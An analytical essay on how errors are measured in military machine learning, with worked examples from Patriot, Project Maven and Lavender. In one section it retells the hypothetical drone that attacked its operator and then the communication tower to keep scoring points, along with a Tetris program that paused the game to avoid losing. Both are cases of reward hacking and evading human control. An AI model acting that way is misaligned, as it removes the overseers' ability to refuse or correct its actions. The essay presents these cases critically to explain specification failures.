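# Reliability and the interpretation of mission instructions in military machine learning

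## The two concerns and how error is measured

Military machine learning is the use of software by armed forces that learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such software finds vehicles in drone footage, proposes targets, drafts plans and steers munitions. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists Project Maven in the United States, Lavender in Israel, the Saker Scout drone in Ukraine and the Russian Lancet among systems already deployed. Some of these are decision-support systems, which give information, proposed targets or plans to the people who make the decisions. Others are close to being autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated.

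One concern about military machine learning is platform fallibility, in which the software fails at a task it was given correctly, for example by mistaking a tractor for a tank or getting lost when the satellite signal drops. The other is misreading of instructions, in which the software acts on an interpretation of its orders that differs from what the commander meant. The term doesn't imply a mind, since a very simple program can misread instructions in this way. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, covers both concerns in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), where he defines a failure as any situation in which the system "no longer is behaving in accordance with human operator intention". This definition is adequate for deciding whether to field a weapon at all, because a strike on the wrong house does the same damage whichever failure caused it, but it is too coarse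 for measuring or repairing the failure.

In a hypothetical mission, a colonel must keep fuel from reaching an enemy battalion before dawn. The fuel lorries have to cross one bridge, so she sends an armed drone with the order to stop them from crossing it. In one version, the drone waits for the lorries, as she intended, but hits a milk tanker because its outline in the infrared camera resembles that of a military fuel lorry. This is platform fallibility, since the order and the drone's interpretation of it were both sound. In another version, the drone identifies every vehicle correctly and stops the lorries by bombing the bridge. But the colonel's own brigade was due to use the bridge at noon, which everybody on her staff knew but nobody put in the order. This is misreading of instructions, and even a thorough test of the drone's image recognition would not have revealed it.

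More training pictures of milk tankers might fix the misidentification, but they would not solve the bridge problem. A lieutenant given the same order would probably have asked for clarification. Armies handle this problem with human subordinates through commander's intent, the stated purpose and desired end of an operation, which subordinates follow when the detailed order no longer fits.

Other failures often get counted with these two. One is wrong input. Suppose the colonel's database lists a fuel depot that closed last year, and the yard is now a market. A drone that strikes the yard has carried out its order and found the place it was sent to find, so the person to question is whoever keeps the database. Another is an unlawful order. If the colonel orders an attack on a working hospital and the drone carries it out, the machine is still reliable. A third is human misuse, as when an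 officer takes software built to find ships and uses it to pick people out of a crowd. It is not always easy to tell wrong input from a fallible system. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that an infrared satellite supplies no colour and that GPS is never exact to the millimetre, which matters if colour or exact position separates a civilian object from a military one. A system is fallible if its output ignores the known limits of its own sensor, but if somebody else fed it a false report, the fault lies in the input.

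### How a model learns, and where it fails

A model that recognises vehicles starts as a large set of adjustable numbers. Engineers give it pictures that people have labelled "tank", "lorry" or "tree". The model guesses the label of each picture, and a training procedure compares the guess with the label and adjusts the numbers slightly so that the model's next guess for a similar picture will be closer. After many rounds, the numbers encode whatever patterns separate the labels in that collection of pictures.

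The regularities a system learns may not be the ones anybody wanted. Undark's *The Military's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence* retells a hypothetical case from Neil Rowe, a computer scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School. In it, a system learns from American data to recognise friendly forces, and because friendly soldiers in the data tend to be tall, it tags short people as enemies.

The usual test will not reveal the mistake either. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes how engineers commonly split one collection of data at random, train the model on one part and test it on the other. A good score then shows only that the model works on new pictures from the same cameras, seasons and places. If all the friendly soldiers in the training part are tall, those in the testing part will be too, so a model that identifies them by height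 will still score well.

Distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in the training data and the conditions of use, raises the error rate. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that learned on forest scenes and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They also describe a subtler case, in which a weapon's training data covers many climates but its makers check and tune it only in temperate Europe. The tuning fits the weapon to Europe, so it may do worse in the tropics than its training would suggest. War can also change the data in the same place, for example through new uniforms, which Colijn and Podar mention. Errors increase because an ordinary classifier has no label for "unlike anything in the training set", so it assigns an unfamiliar image to one of the labels it has, sometimes with high confidence.

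It is hard to tell from public sources how often this happens in military systems. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy group's policy paper, argues that a targeting algorithm from one environment will give confident but wrong outputs in another, and that neither operators nor current systems can consistently catch these failures in real time. It gives no failure rate. There are also anecdotes, such as one in Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*. In an October 2020 video presentation, an executive of a military sensor company boasted that his algorithm could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In the same video, the algorithm marked a person walking in a car park and a tree as identical targets.

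An enemy can also supply the unfamiliar picture on purpose. Popular Science recounts how researchers put tape on a 35 mph speed sign so that the 3 looked more like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated to 85. Others stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and an object-recognition program identified it as an iPod. Both systems were civilian, and neither trick yields an error rate, but deception changes what such a rate means. If a model errs on 2 per cent of pictures that nobody has tampered with, that figure describes how often it fails on ordinary scenes, and an enemy who finds one of those failures can stage the scene repeatedly.

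### Objectives that leave something out

Misreading of instructions has a different cause. Engineers give a machine its objective as a score to increase or an instruction to carry out, and either one includes only what someone thought to put in. Scharre wrote in 2016 that autonomous systems do exactly what they are programmed to do and lack the common sense to deviate from it. Language models, which learn from large amounts of text and answer requests in ordinary language, can now fill some of the gaps in an order automatically, but translating orders into machine tasks brings its own difficulties.

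The best-known illustration is a simulation that never took place. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, and DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone* gives his account. He said a drone learned to find and destroy surface-to-air missiles through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and a training procedure strengthens those that score points. The drone earned points for each missile it destroyed and lost points each time a human operator refused permission to fire, so it killed the operator. After the trainers took points away for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to send the refusals.

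After the story spread around the world, Hamilton said he "misspoke". He said the scenario was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way, in reality or in simulation. An Air Force spokesperson confirmed that no such simulation had run. However, PC Gamer's *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all* quotes Hamilton as saying that nobody would need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that he did not think the incident could have happened as described.

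The story is useful for its scoring scheme, but it is no evidence that drones attack their operators or ever would. The drone gets points for destroying missiles and none for keeping the operator alive, because the people who wrote the scheme took the operator's life for granted. The repair penalizes killing the operator but not destroying the tower, and a further repair that protected the tower would still leave out something else. Milder omissions of this sort do occur in real systems. Scharre, who doubted Hamilton's account from the start, told DefenseScoop that surprises in reinforcement learning come from programs that take directions literally or find a hack in the reward, and rarely from a program with some higher understanding turning on its controller. His example is a program that learned to pause Tetris before the last brick fell, so that it never lost.

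Misread instructions are harder to count than misidentified objects. To mark an answer wrong, an examiner has to know the right one. A picture of a lorry needs only a one-word label, but for the bridge the examiner has to write down beforehand everything the colonel took for granted. This is one reason the standard measures of error come from recognition.

### Precision, recall and the rare target

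A false positive is something that the system wrongly reports as a target. Recall is the share of real targets that the system reports, and precision is the share of reported targets that are real. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless objects that the system reports as targets. People often confuse it with the share of reports that are wrong, which can be very different.

Suppose a drone's camera passes over 1,000 objects, of which 20 are military, and the system has a recall of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. It reports 18 of the 20 military objects and misses 2. It also wrongly reports 5 per cent of the other 980 objects, or 49. Of the 67 reported targets, 18 are real. Precision is therefore 18/67, or 27 per cent, so nearly three in four reports are wrong.

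Precision can change even if the system stays the same, because it also depends on the share of objects in the scene that are military. It equals rp / (rp + f(1 − p)), where r is recall, f is the false-positive rate and p is that share. The table keeps the system the same and varies only the number of military objects among the 1,000.

| Military objects in 1,000 | Real targets reported | False positives | Precision |
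|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |

A maker who tests on a collection that is half tanks can therefore report a precision of 95 per cent in good faith, while the buyer who flies the system over a town will get a much lower one. To reach a precision of 90 per cent with 20 military objects in 1,000 and the same recall, the system could make only 2 false positives among the other 980 objects, a rate of about 0.2 per cent. Overall accuracy, the share of all objects the system classifies correctly, does not reveal this problem. It is 94.9 per cent in the worked example, but would be 98 per cent for a broken system that never reported anything.

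*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, an article on the ethics of such weapons, faults some of their critics for treating reliability as a simple measure that is easy to derive. The table supports this criticism, but it applies equally to careless advocates.

Most recognition systems attach a confidence to each detection, and users set a threshold below which the system does not report it. Raising the threshold usually increases precision but lowers recall. Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a hundred reports carry a confidence of 80 per cent and about eighty turn out to be real targets, the system is well calibrated at that level. If only fifty do, it is overconfident, and an officer who relies on the number will strike too readily. Good calibration lets users know when to check a report again. But engineers measure calibration,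 like accuracy, on test data, and distribution shift can make both worse.

### How much a clean record proves

A system that passes every trial may still be unreliable. If a system fails with probability q on each independent trial, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for q gives about 3/n. This result is known as the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence. A hundred flights without a failure therefore support a claim that the rate is below about 3 per cent, while a claim of less than one in a thousand needs about 3,000 flights. A drone that fails on one mission in a hundred still has a 37 per cent chance of completing a hundred trials without a failure.

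Estimating a failure rate from repeated trials requires the trials to be independent. A hundred runs against the same parked vehicles on the same afternoon are closer to one trial than to a hundred, and no number of runs in Nevada bounds the failure rate over a city in fog. American practice separates developmental testing, which asks whether a system meets its specification, from operational testing, which asks whether ordinary units can use it under realistic conditions. The Department of Defense has issued guidance on both for AI-enabled systems, in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) warns that technical measures of a system's performance may not correlate directly with how it performs in operations.

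An error rate also needs to be compared with that of people doing the same task. Getting 10 per cent wrong is a poor result if trained analysts get 2 per cent wrong and an excellent one if they get 30 per cent wrong. The analysts must have the same pictures, time and background information as the system, because differences in any of these could affect the result. The accuracy figures for Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for recognising objects in surveillance footage, need the same kind of comparison. For a decision-support system, it is more informative to compare people working alone with people using the machine, since what matters is the final decision.

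Even a fair baseline does not capture what kinds of errors a model makes or whether many systems will fail at once. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, accept that models can match or exceed people on average, but argue that models fail in a fundamentally different way, with errors that look nonsensical to a person. A colleague can often guess where a tired analyst will make a mistake, but it is harder to guess that a model will mistake a tree for a man. Scharre adds that a flaw in one weapon is present in every copy of it, so many could fail at once, whereas a thousand soldiers seldom make the same mistake together.

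### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Misidentification and excessive trust in machines both predate machine learning. Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, classifies the objects its radar tracks using criteria that people programmed. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counts three friendly-fire incidents because it includes an American aircraft that fired on a Patriot battery.

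The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) sets out the chain of causes found by the British inquiry into the Tornado. As the aircraft began its descent towards its base in Kuwait, its flight path met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered missiles of this type from all over the world, not only those that Iraq might have. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the battery's coded challenge, had a fault that the crew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted challenge. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the soldiers lacked a wider picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to act, and they fired in compliance with their rules of engagement,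 the orders stating when, where and against whom they may use force. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed.

The Tornado case is mostly one of platform fallibility, because the machine had the right task, telling missiles from aircraft, and failed at it. But the missing transponder signal was wrong input, and the inquiry considered the rules of engagement too weak to prevent the mistake, so no single heading fully explains the case.

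The Patriot figures also show that when targets are rare, the same errors can produce a high rate or a very low one, depending on what they are divided by. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the US Army, counts 11 engagements by American units, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports the resulting 18 per cent as the fratricide rate, which corresponds to a precision of 82 per cent. The Defense Science Board compares the nine missile engagements with some 41,000 coalition sorties. Two aircraft in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, and since the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, the rate per observation was lower still.

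In the F/A-18 case, the operator approved the computer's recommendation to fire "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him", according to a Center for Naval Analyses study cited in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Hawley uses the term for Patriot's crews but does not put much of the blame on them, writing that in one sense they did what the Army had trained them to do. Operational tests had already shown that the system misclassified tracks, and software upgrades did not fully fix this. Operator training did not cover the problem. It drilled routines and taught soldiers to trust the machine.

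The Army later changed its procedures. Brookings notes that by about 2020 the Army's manual allowed crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode, with a person deciding whether and when to fire. The computer had mistaken the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile. Against those missiles and ballistic missiles, crews could still choose either mode, and they typically left the system in automatic.

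## Project Maven and the accuracy of military image recognition

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in April 2017, trained models on labelled pictures to find people, vehicles and buildings in drone video. Patriot's programmers, by contrast, had described by hand what an incoming missile looks like to a radar. US forces were recording far more video than anyone could watch. Air University's *Project Maven Industry Day Pursues Artificial Intelligence for DoD Challenges* says the project's first task was computer vision, software that recognises objects in pictures, to help analysts struggling with that volume.

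Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project until 2021, and his backers meant from the outset to use the software for targeting, according to *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026), an excerpt from Manson's book about the project. Cukor also pushed the military to use barely tested models in real wars, arguing that nothing else would improve the models or teach soldiers how to use them.

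The name "Maven" refers to both a set of image recognition models and a software platform. The models take a picture and return labeled boxes. The platform, Maven Smart System, was built mainly by the data company Palantir and shows those boxes on a map beside radar data, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly troops. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide by the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the models as one feed among many. US Central Command's version of the platform drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

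The error rate of the recognition models therefore does not measure the error rate of the platform, and neither measures the share of strikes that hit the wrong target. For example, a test of the models would not detect incorrect input from one of the other feeds.

### From a labelled image to a proposed strike

Training a single Maven model might take 10,000 accurately labeled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book. The early models judged each video frame separately, so the box around a car flickered when the model detected the car in one frame and missed it in the next. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson told Hendrix (2026) that the flickering distracted drone analysts in Somalia, that the models marked everything in view, and that the analysts soon stopped using the software. The shape of the mark also mattered, because a solid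 blob could cover an object on a man's shoulder that might be a weapon, while an outline left it visible.

Detecting an object in an image does not give its map position, so in the first trials a Navy and Marine Corps program called Minotaur supplied the coordinates. The Maven Smart System now places detections on its own map, with potential targets outlined in yellow and friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones shown in blue. These details come from *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of a Bloomberg report from early 2024.

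An analyst then checks whether the label is right. If it is, the user can compare the aircraft or launchers in the area by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result, all on the same platform. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an early exercise of this kind, held in North Carolina in the summer of 2020. The software scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps looked at the picture and agreed, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

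People still make the final decision to strike, so the platform is a decision-support system, but they do less of the work before that decision. The team that Manson visited in 2023 and 2024 had people at six points in its decision cycle. She told Hendrix that, with the Maven Smart System, computers were replacing them at three of those points, and at another a person was becoming a supervisor. How much the remaining human checks catch depends on how people carry them out. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, another review of the book, quotes an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm in a rapid staccato: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

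The platform has since added language models, in practice Anthropic's Claude, whose terms of use the company and the Pentagon are now disputing. These models process thousands of detections, look for patterns over time and help analysts develop possible courses of action, but they do not detect objects such as tanks in the images. Accuracy figures for image recognition would not reflect a wrong inference at that stage.

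### What the accuracy figures measure

The oldest published figures come from a trial in the Middle East in December 2017, which Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reported the same month. The models analysed video from a ScanEagle, a small surveillance drone. A few days into the trial, they correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 per cent of the time. Just over a week in, after the team had revised the software six times, accuracy had risen to about 80 per cent.

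The team had trained the models on thousands of hours of archived drone video, but the place where the ScanEagle flew looked different. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, mentioned more scrub, fewer buildings, and animals that had not been in the training footage. The trial is therefore a small example of distribution shift and a quick repair. The models reached 80 per cent after engineers had just adjusted them to that location, so the figure is little evidence of how they would have done at the next one. The account also omits how many objects the team counted and how many boxes the software drew where there was no object.

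Manson's book describes the project's first months much less favourably. According to Kraus's account of the book, special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. They partly changed their minds after a Maven contractor helped them use it, but more than half of its detections were still wrong. Some models labelled clouds as flying school buses.

One account concerns Somalia and the other the Middle East, so they may describe different deployments. But the same software could also be both 80 per cent right and more than half wrong on the same day. Suppose 100 real objects pass under the drone. The model labels 80 of them correctly and misses the rest, and it also draws 100 boxes round bushes and shadows. Its recall, the share of real objects it identifies, is 80 per cent. Its precision, the share of its boxes that are correct, is 80 out of 180, or 44 per cent,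 so 56 per cent of its boxes are wrong. "Accuracy" can mean either recall or precision, and officials who quote it rarely explain which they mean.

In the best-known comparison with people, which Bloomberg reported in early 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, while analysts of the 18th Airborne Corps managed 84 per cent. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* does not specify whether these figures are recall or precision, or whether the analysts had the same pictures and the same time. Human baselines of any sort are rare in this field, but this one may no longer reflect Maven's performance. The corps and its contractors revised the platform in 90-day cycles, so the tested model may have been out of date before the figures were published.

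Terrain affects success rates more than anything else in these accounts. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan dropped to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. It again does not define success. The review also reports that the algorithms struggled with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had blown off, but its 30 per cent figure is for jungle. Maven's success rate is sometimes said to have fallen below 30 per cent in snow, which is best treated as unconfirmed.

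Manson said in an interview, *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), that in the first weeks of the Russian invasion of Ukraine in 2022 the models were not adapted to the country, to snow or to tanks. The Americans gathered more satellite images, including some of the long column of armoured vehicles heading for Kyiv, and had their contractors retrain the models overnight. Over 2021 and 2022 the project cut more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

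Retraining can address distribution shift, but only after somebody has noticed the problem. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reports that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps saw the algorithms get worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve them. Those soldiers could see for themselves what was in the pictures. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, relies on the same condition when it argues that operators can, at least in principle, verify a model's identification of a vehicle and have the model retrained if it was wrong. Operators can't provide this correction if they have no time to check the identification or no second source to check it against.

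Manson's book reports that long after its arrival in Ukraine, Maven was still producing ten false detections for every square kilometre it assessed. Engineers often count false alarms by area because any patch of ground can set off a detector, which leaves no obvious number of harmless objects to divide by. At that rate, a district ten kilometres by ten would produce 1,000 false detections. If the district held 50 real military vehicles and the software found every one, fewer than 5 per cent of its detections would be correct. The review gives no count of correct detections and no confidence threshold, so Maven's precision in Ukraine remains unknown. But the false alarm rate shows why a human check was indispensable there, and how much work it involved.

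### The Air Force's overconfident model

None of these figures shows whether Maven's models indicated when they were likely to be wrong. The clearest public evidence on that point comes from a test of a different program's experimental target-recognition system, which Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described in 2021. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the original report of his remarks, says the system performed well under ideal conditions, with data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile from an angle. When it then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", in Simpson's words, while its confidence was 90 per cent.

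With calibration this poor, raising the confidence threshold might have done little to reduce false positives. If the confidence scores were clustered near 90 per cent, a commander who told the system to hide everything below 80 per cent would have removed almost none of the mistakes. Simpson considered this more worrying than the low accuracy.

He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. The failure still counts as platform fallibility rather than wrong input, because the second sensor was delivering genuine data on the missiles. More training data would be the obvious remedy, but it is harder for an air force to get than for a car maker, because very few people can film Chinese or Russian missiles, while anyone can film pedestrians from every side. Developers therefore use synthetic images, which are generated from real ones.

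A 2026 article in Air Force Times somewhat overstates the experiment by describing the 25 per cent as accuracy "in real conditions". The original report describes a test with a changed sensor and viewing angle, and nothing in it suggests that the system had been used in the field. The report also does not give the number of images, and Simpson's "maybe about" indicates that the figure was an estimate. The result shows that a model's confidence can stay high while its accuracy collapses, but it does not establish a general error rate for American targeting software.

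### Volume, speed and a targeting cell of twenty

The case for Maven starts with the amount of imagery that goes unexamined. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. The Pentagon collects far more than Maxar. Cukor has said that before such software, analysts spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

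Even a mediocre model can be worth having when analysts can't look at most of the imagery. Suppose the 60 and 84 per cent are recall, analysts have time for a tenth of the day's imagery, and targets are spread evenly through it. Working alone, the analysts find 84 per cent of the targets in that tenth, or about 8 per cent of all targets. A model that scans everything finds 60 per cent. If analysts then check its boxes and correctly confirm 84 per cent of the real ones, together they find about half of all targets, six times what the analysts found alone. This holds only if checking false boxes doesn't use up the time saved, so the missing false-positive figures are important to both Maven's advocates and its critics.

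Speed can also protect people on the ground. American forces were once about to launch a drone strike when an analyst saw a shepherd walking into the picture. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to notice him, but when the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. During a raid in Somalia, a model picked out a man hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. One Maven veteran told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human". The two episodes show that the model can find people whom analysts miss or notice late, but they don't support that broader claim, because a model that often marked people who weren't there could also have found both men.

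The 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Participants practise finding possible targets, filtering out those they may not lawfully attack, ranking the rest and assigning them to firing units. They begin with simulations and end by firing live rounds at practice targets. According to Probasco, who interviewed participants and watched a development exercise in June 2023, the corps used the system to match the performance of the targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many regard as the most efficient in American history. The corps did this with roughly 20 people in its cell, compared with more than 2,000 in Iraq.

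That is a hundredfold saving in staff, which would be remarkable even if the comparison were off by a wide margin. However, it compares an exercise with a war, and it measures efficiency rather than accuracy. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project at the corps, also judged its progress by how efficient targeting became. Probasco's study deliberately omits operational details and gives no error rate for either cell. An exercise would be a good place to measure error rates, since the organisers know where every practice target is and which other objects are harmless.

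Later figures also concern speed. An official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of Maven's image-recognition work in 2022, told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that with language models it had reached 5,000. These figures measure capacity, not how many of the 5,000 would be the right targets. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the platform's help in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, but Manson cautioned in her interview with Hendrix that AI was not necessarily the reason.

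Faster targeting can produce more errors even when the software's accuracy stays the same. If 5 per cent of proposed targets are wrong, a force that handles 1,000 a day has 50 errors to catch, and one that handles 5,000 has 250. Whether more errors go uncaught depends on the people checking the targets. Army leaders hope that firing units will one day make 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If a cell of 20 shared that load equally and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. GZERO Media (2026), drawing on Manson, reports that the ability to verify and cross-check is quietly eroding as the process speeds up.

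Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Removing that work can speed up targeting without reducing the time analysts spend examining images. CSIS therefore argues that the platform can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Testing this claim would require comparing how long analysts looked at each target, and how often they were wrong, before and after the change, but CSIS offers no such comparison.

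Claims that the system has improved also come without figures. CSIS writes that by all accounts its performance has risen dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, and Kurilla credited the software with "improving speed and precision of targeting teams", presumably using "precision" in its everyday sense. The system probably has improved, since the first models were poor and the developers revised them often. But the Pentagon has kept the project exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years, as Kraus notes, so most of what outsiders know about Maven's errors has come from journalists. Manson, who interviewed hundreds of people for her book, still describes AI in 2026 as a "narrow, faulty tool" whose limits the US military is discovering as it goes.

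## Lavender and a ten per cent error rate applied to people

Lavender, an Israeli military system, reportedly searched for members of armed groups among almost everyone in the Gaza Strip. Software that does this has to infer membership from indirect signs, such as whom a person telephones, so an officer cannot check the result against a picture, as they can with a label on a Maven image. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Israeli news site Local Call. Its sources are six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies much of what they said.

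The claim that Lavender rates people by their resemblance to known militants has firmer support. In early 2023, before the war, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described such a tool in a lecture. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes it was either Lavender or a tool with the same underlying technology. The organisation classes Lavender as a source of information for military planners, not an autonomous weapon, because people decide on each attack separately.

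### From known members to a list

The officers say Lavender draws on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Its developers trained it on the records of people whom Israeli intelligence had already identified as operatives of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The model learned which features those records had in common, then rated almost every resident from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Officers chose a threshold, and everyone above it became a potential target. In a 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200 suggests features for such a machine, including membership of a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequent changes of phone or address. The book doesn't mention Lavender, so Lavender may use different ones.

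Human Rights Watch identifies the method as positive-unlabelled learning, based on the lecture. An ordinary classifier learns from examples of both kinds, such as tanks and non-tanks. Here only known members are labelled, and everyone else is either a civilian or an undiscovered member. A common solution is to train a model to tell labelled people from unlabelled ones. For a person with features x, the model then estimates c × P(member | x), where c is the share of all members who are labelled. Dividing by c gives the probability of membership.

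That step is valid only if the labelled members are typical of all members. In Gaza they probably were not. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, so the model would probably have learned mostly from better-known militants and then had to find ordinary fighters. Human Rights Watch says the process relies to a large degree on "unsubstantiated guesswork", which is too harsh on the method in general but a fair warning about using it in Gaza.

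The war may also have made some of the signs misleading. On 13 October 2023 the IDF told everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to go south. Civilians who fled changed address, and many lost or swapped their phones. If Lavender counted such changes as suspicious and nobody adjusted it, their ratings would have risen.

### What the 90 per cent measured

+972 reports that Lavender was at first only an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people it had marked, and judged 90 per cent of the classifications correct. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. According to B., the system generated 37,000 potential targets "at its peak". If 10 per cent of those were wrong, it had wrongly marked 3,700 people.

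Because the staff drew their sample from people whom Lavender had already marked, the 90 per cent is a precision figure, the share of marked people who were real targets. It doesn't mean that Lavender misjudged one Gazan in ten. If 40,000 residents were militants and 2.26 million were not, wrongly marking a tenth of the second group would have put 226,000 innocent people on the list. Wrongly marking 3,700 of them is an error for about one in 600, which is a very low false-positive rate. But when a whole population is searched for a small group, even a small rise in that rate can lower precision considerably. At twice the rate, about one in 300, with the same number of militants found, the list would have held about 7,400 innocent people and its precision would have been 82 per cent.

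The size of the sample is a lesser worry. If the sample had 300 people, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points either way, which means between roughly 2,400 and 5,000 wrong names in 37,000. That range assumes the sample came from the same list, but officers kept moving the threshold. B. said that they attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets. A lower threshold adds people who resemble known members less, so more of them are likely to be civilians. For instance, if the check covered a list of 20,000 names and officers later added 17,000, of which only 70 per cent were right, the full list would contain 7,100 errors, or 19 per cent. +972 doesn't give the threshold at the time of the check or the one that produced the 37,000.

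It is also unclear what the checkers counted as correct. +972 says in one place that they checked for "affiliation with Hamas", and in another that the remaining 10 per cent were people outside Hamas's military wing. These are different tests, because Hamas also ran Gaza's government and police. If 80 of every 100 marked people were fighters, 10 worked in civil defence and 10 had no connection with Hamas, a checker who accepted any affiliation would find 90 per cent correct, and one who accepted only fighters would find 80 per cent. Among 37,000 marked people, those rates would mean 3,700 and 7,400 errors respectively.

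None of these numbers is a count of deaths. The officers disagree about when the army was striking junior operatives. One said the mass bombing of them lasted only the first week or two, so it would have ended at about the time of the reported approval. Another said everyone on Lavender's lists went into the programs that tracked people to their homes, but only a few weeks later. A correct classification could also lead to civilian deaths, since the officers said the army preferred to bomb these men at home and for a time accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. The IDF told +972 that it assesses the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each target individually.

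### The order contained in the labels

Developers tell a system of this kind to find the fighters of Hamas's military wing through training examples rather than a written order. The model searches for people who resemble those the developers labelled as members. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 that the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers.

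A rescue worker's phone records might show night shifts, bursts of calls after an explosion and frequent contact with the police. A model that has learned to treat this pattern as a sign of membership will give higher ratings to anyone else who shares it, including people who have never worked for Hamas. The source warned that labels from people with civilian patterns of communication would lead the system to select more civilians.

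If the commander wanted only fighters, this is a misreading of instructions that happens before the model calculates any ratings. In the colonel's case, the order to the drone left out her brigade's need for the bridge, whereas here the labels added people the order didn't cover. Testing on examples held back from the same training data would not reveal the problem, because those examples have the same loose labels, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help either.

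The IDF (2024) says its procedures allow attacks on members of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, and on people who take a direct part in hostilities. By that standard, labelling civil defence workers as operatives misstates the order. But B. said that the definition of an operative was at times broader, and that Lavender then flagged police officers and civil defence personnel. If commanders wanted those people on the list, the system followed its instructions and the fault was in the order.

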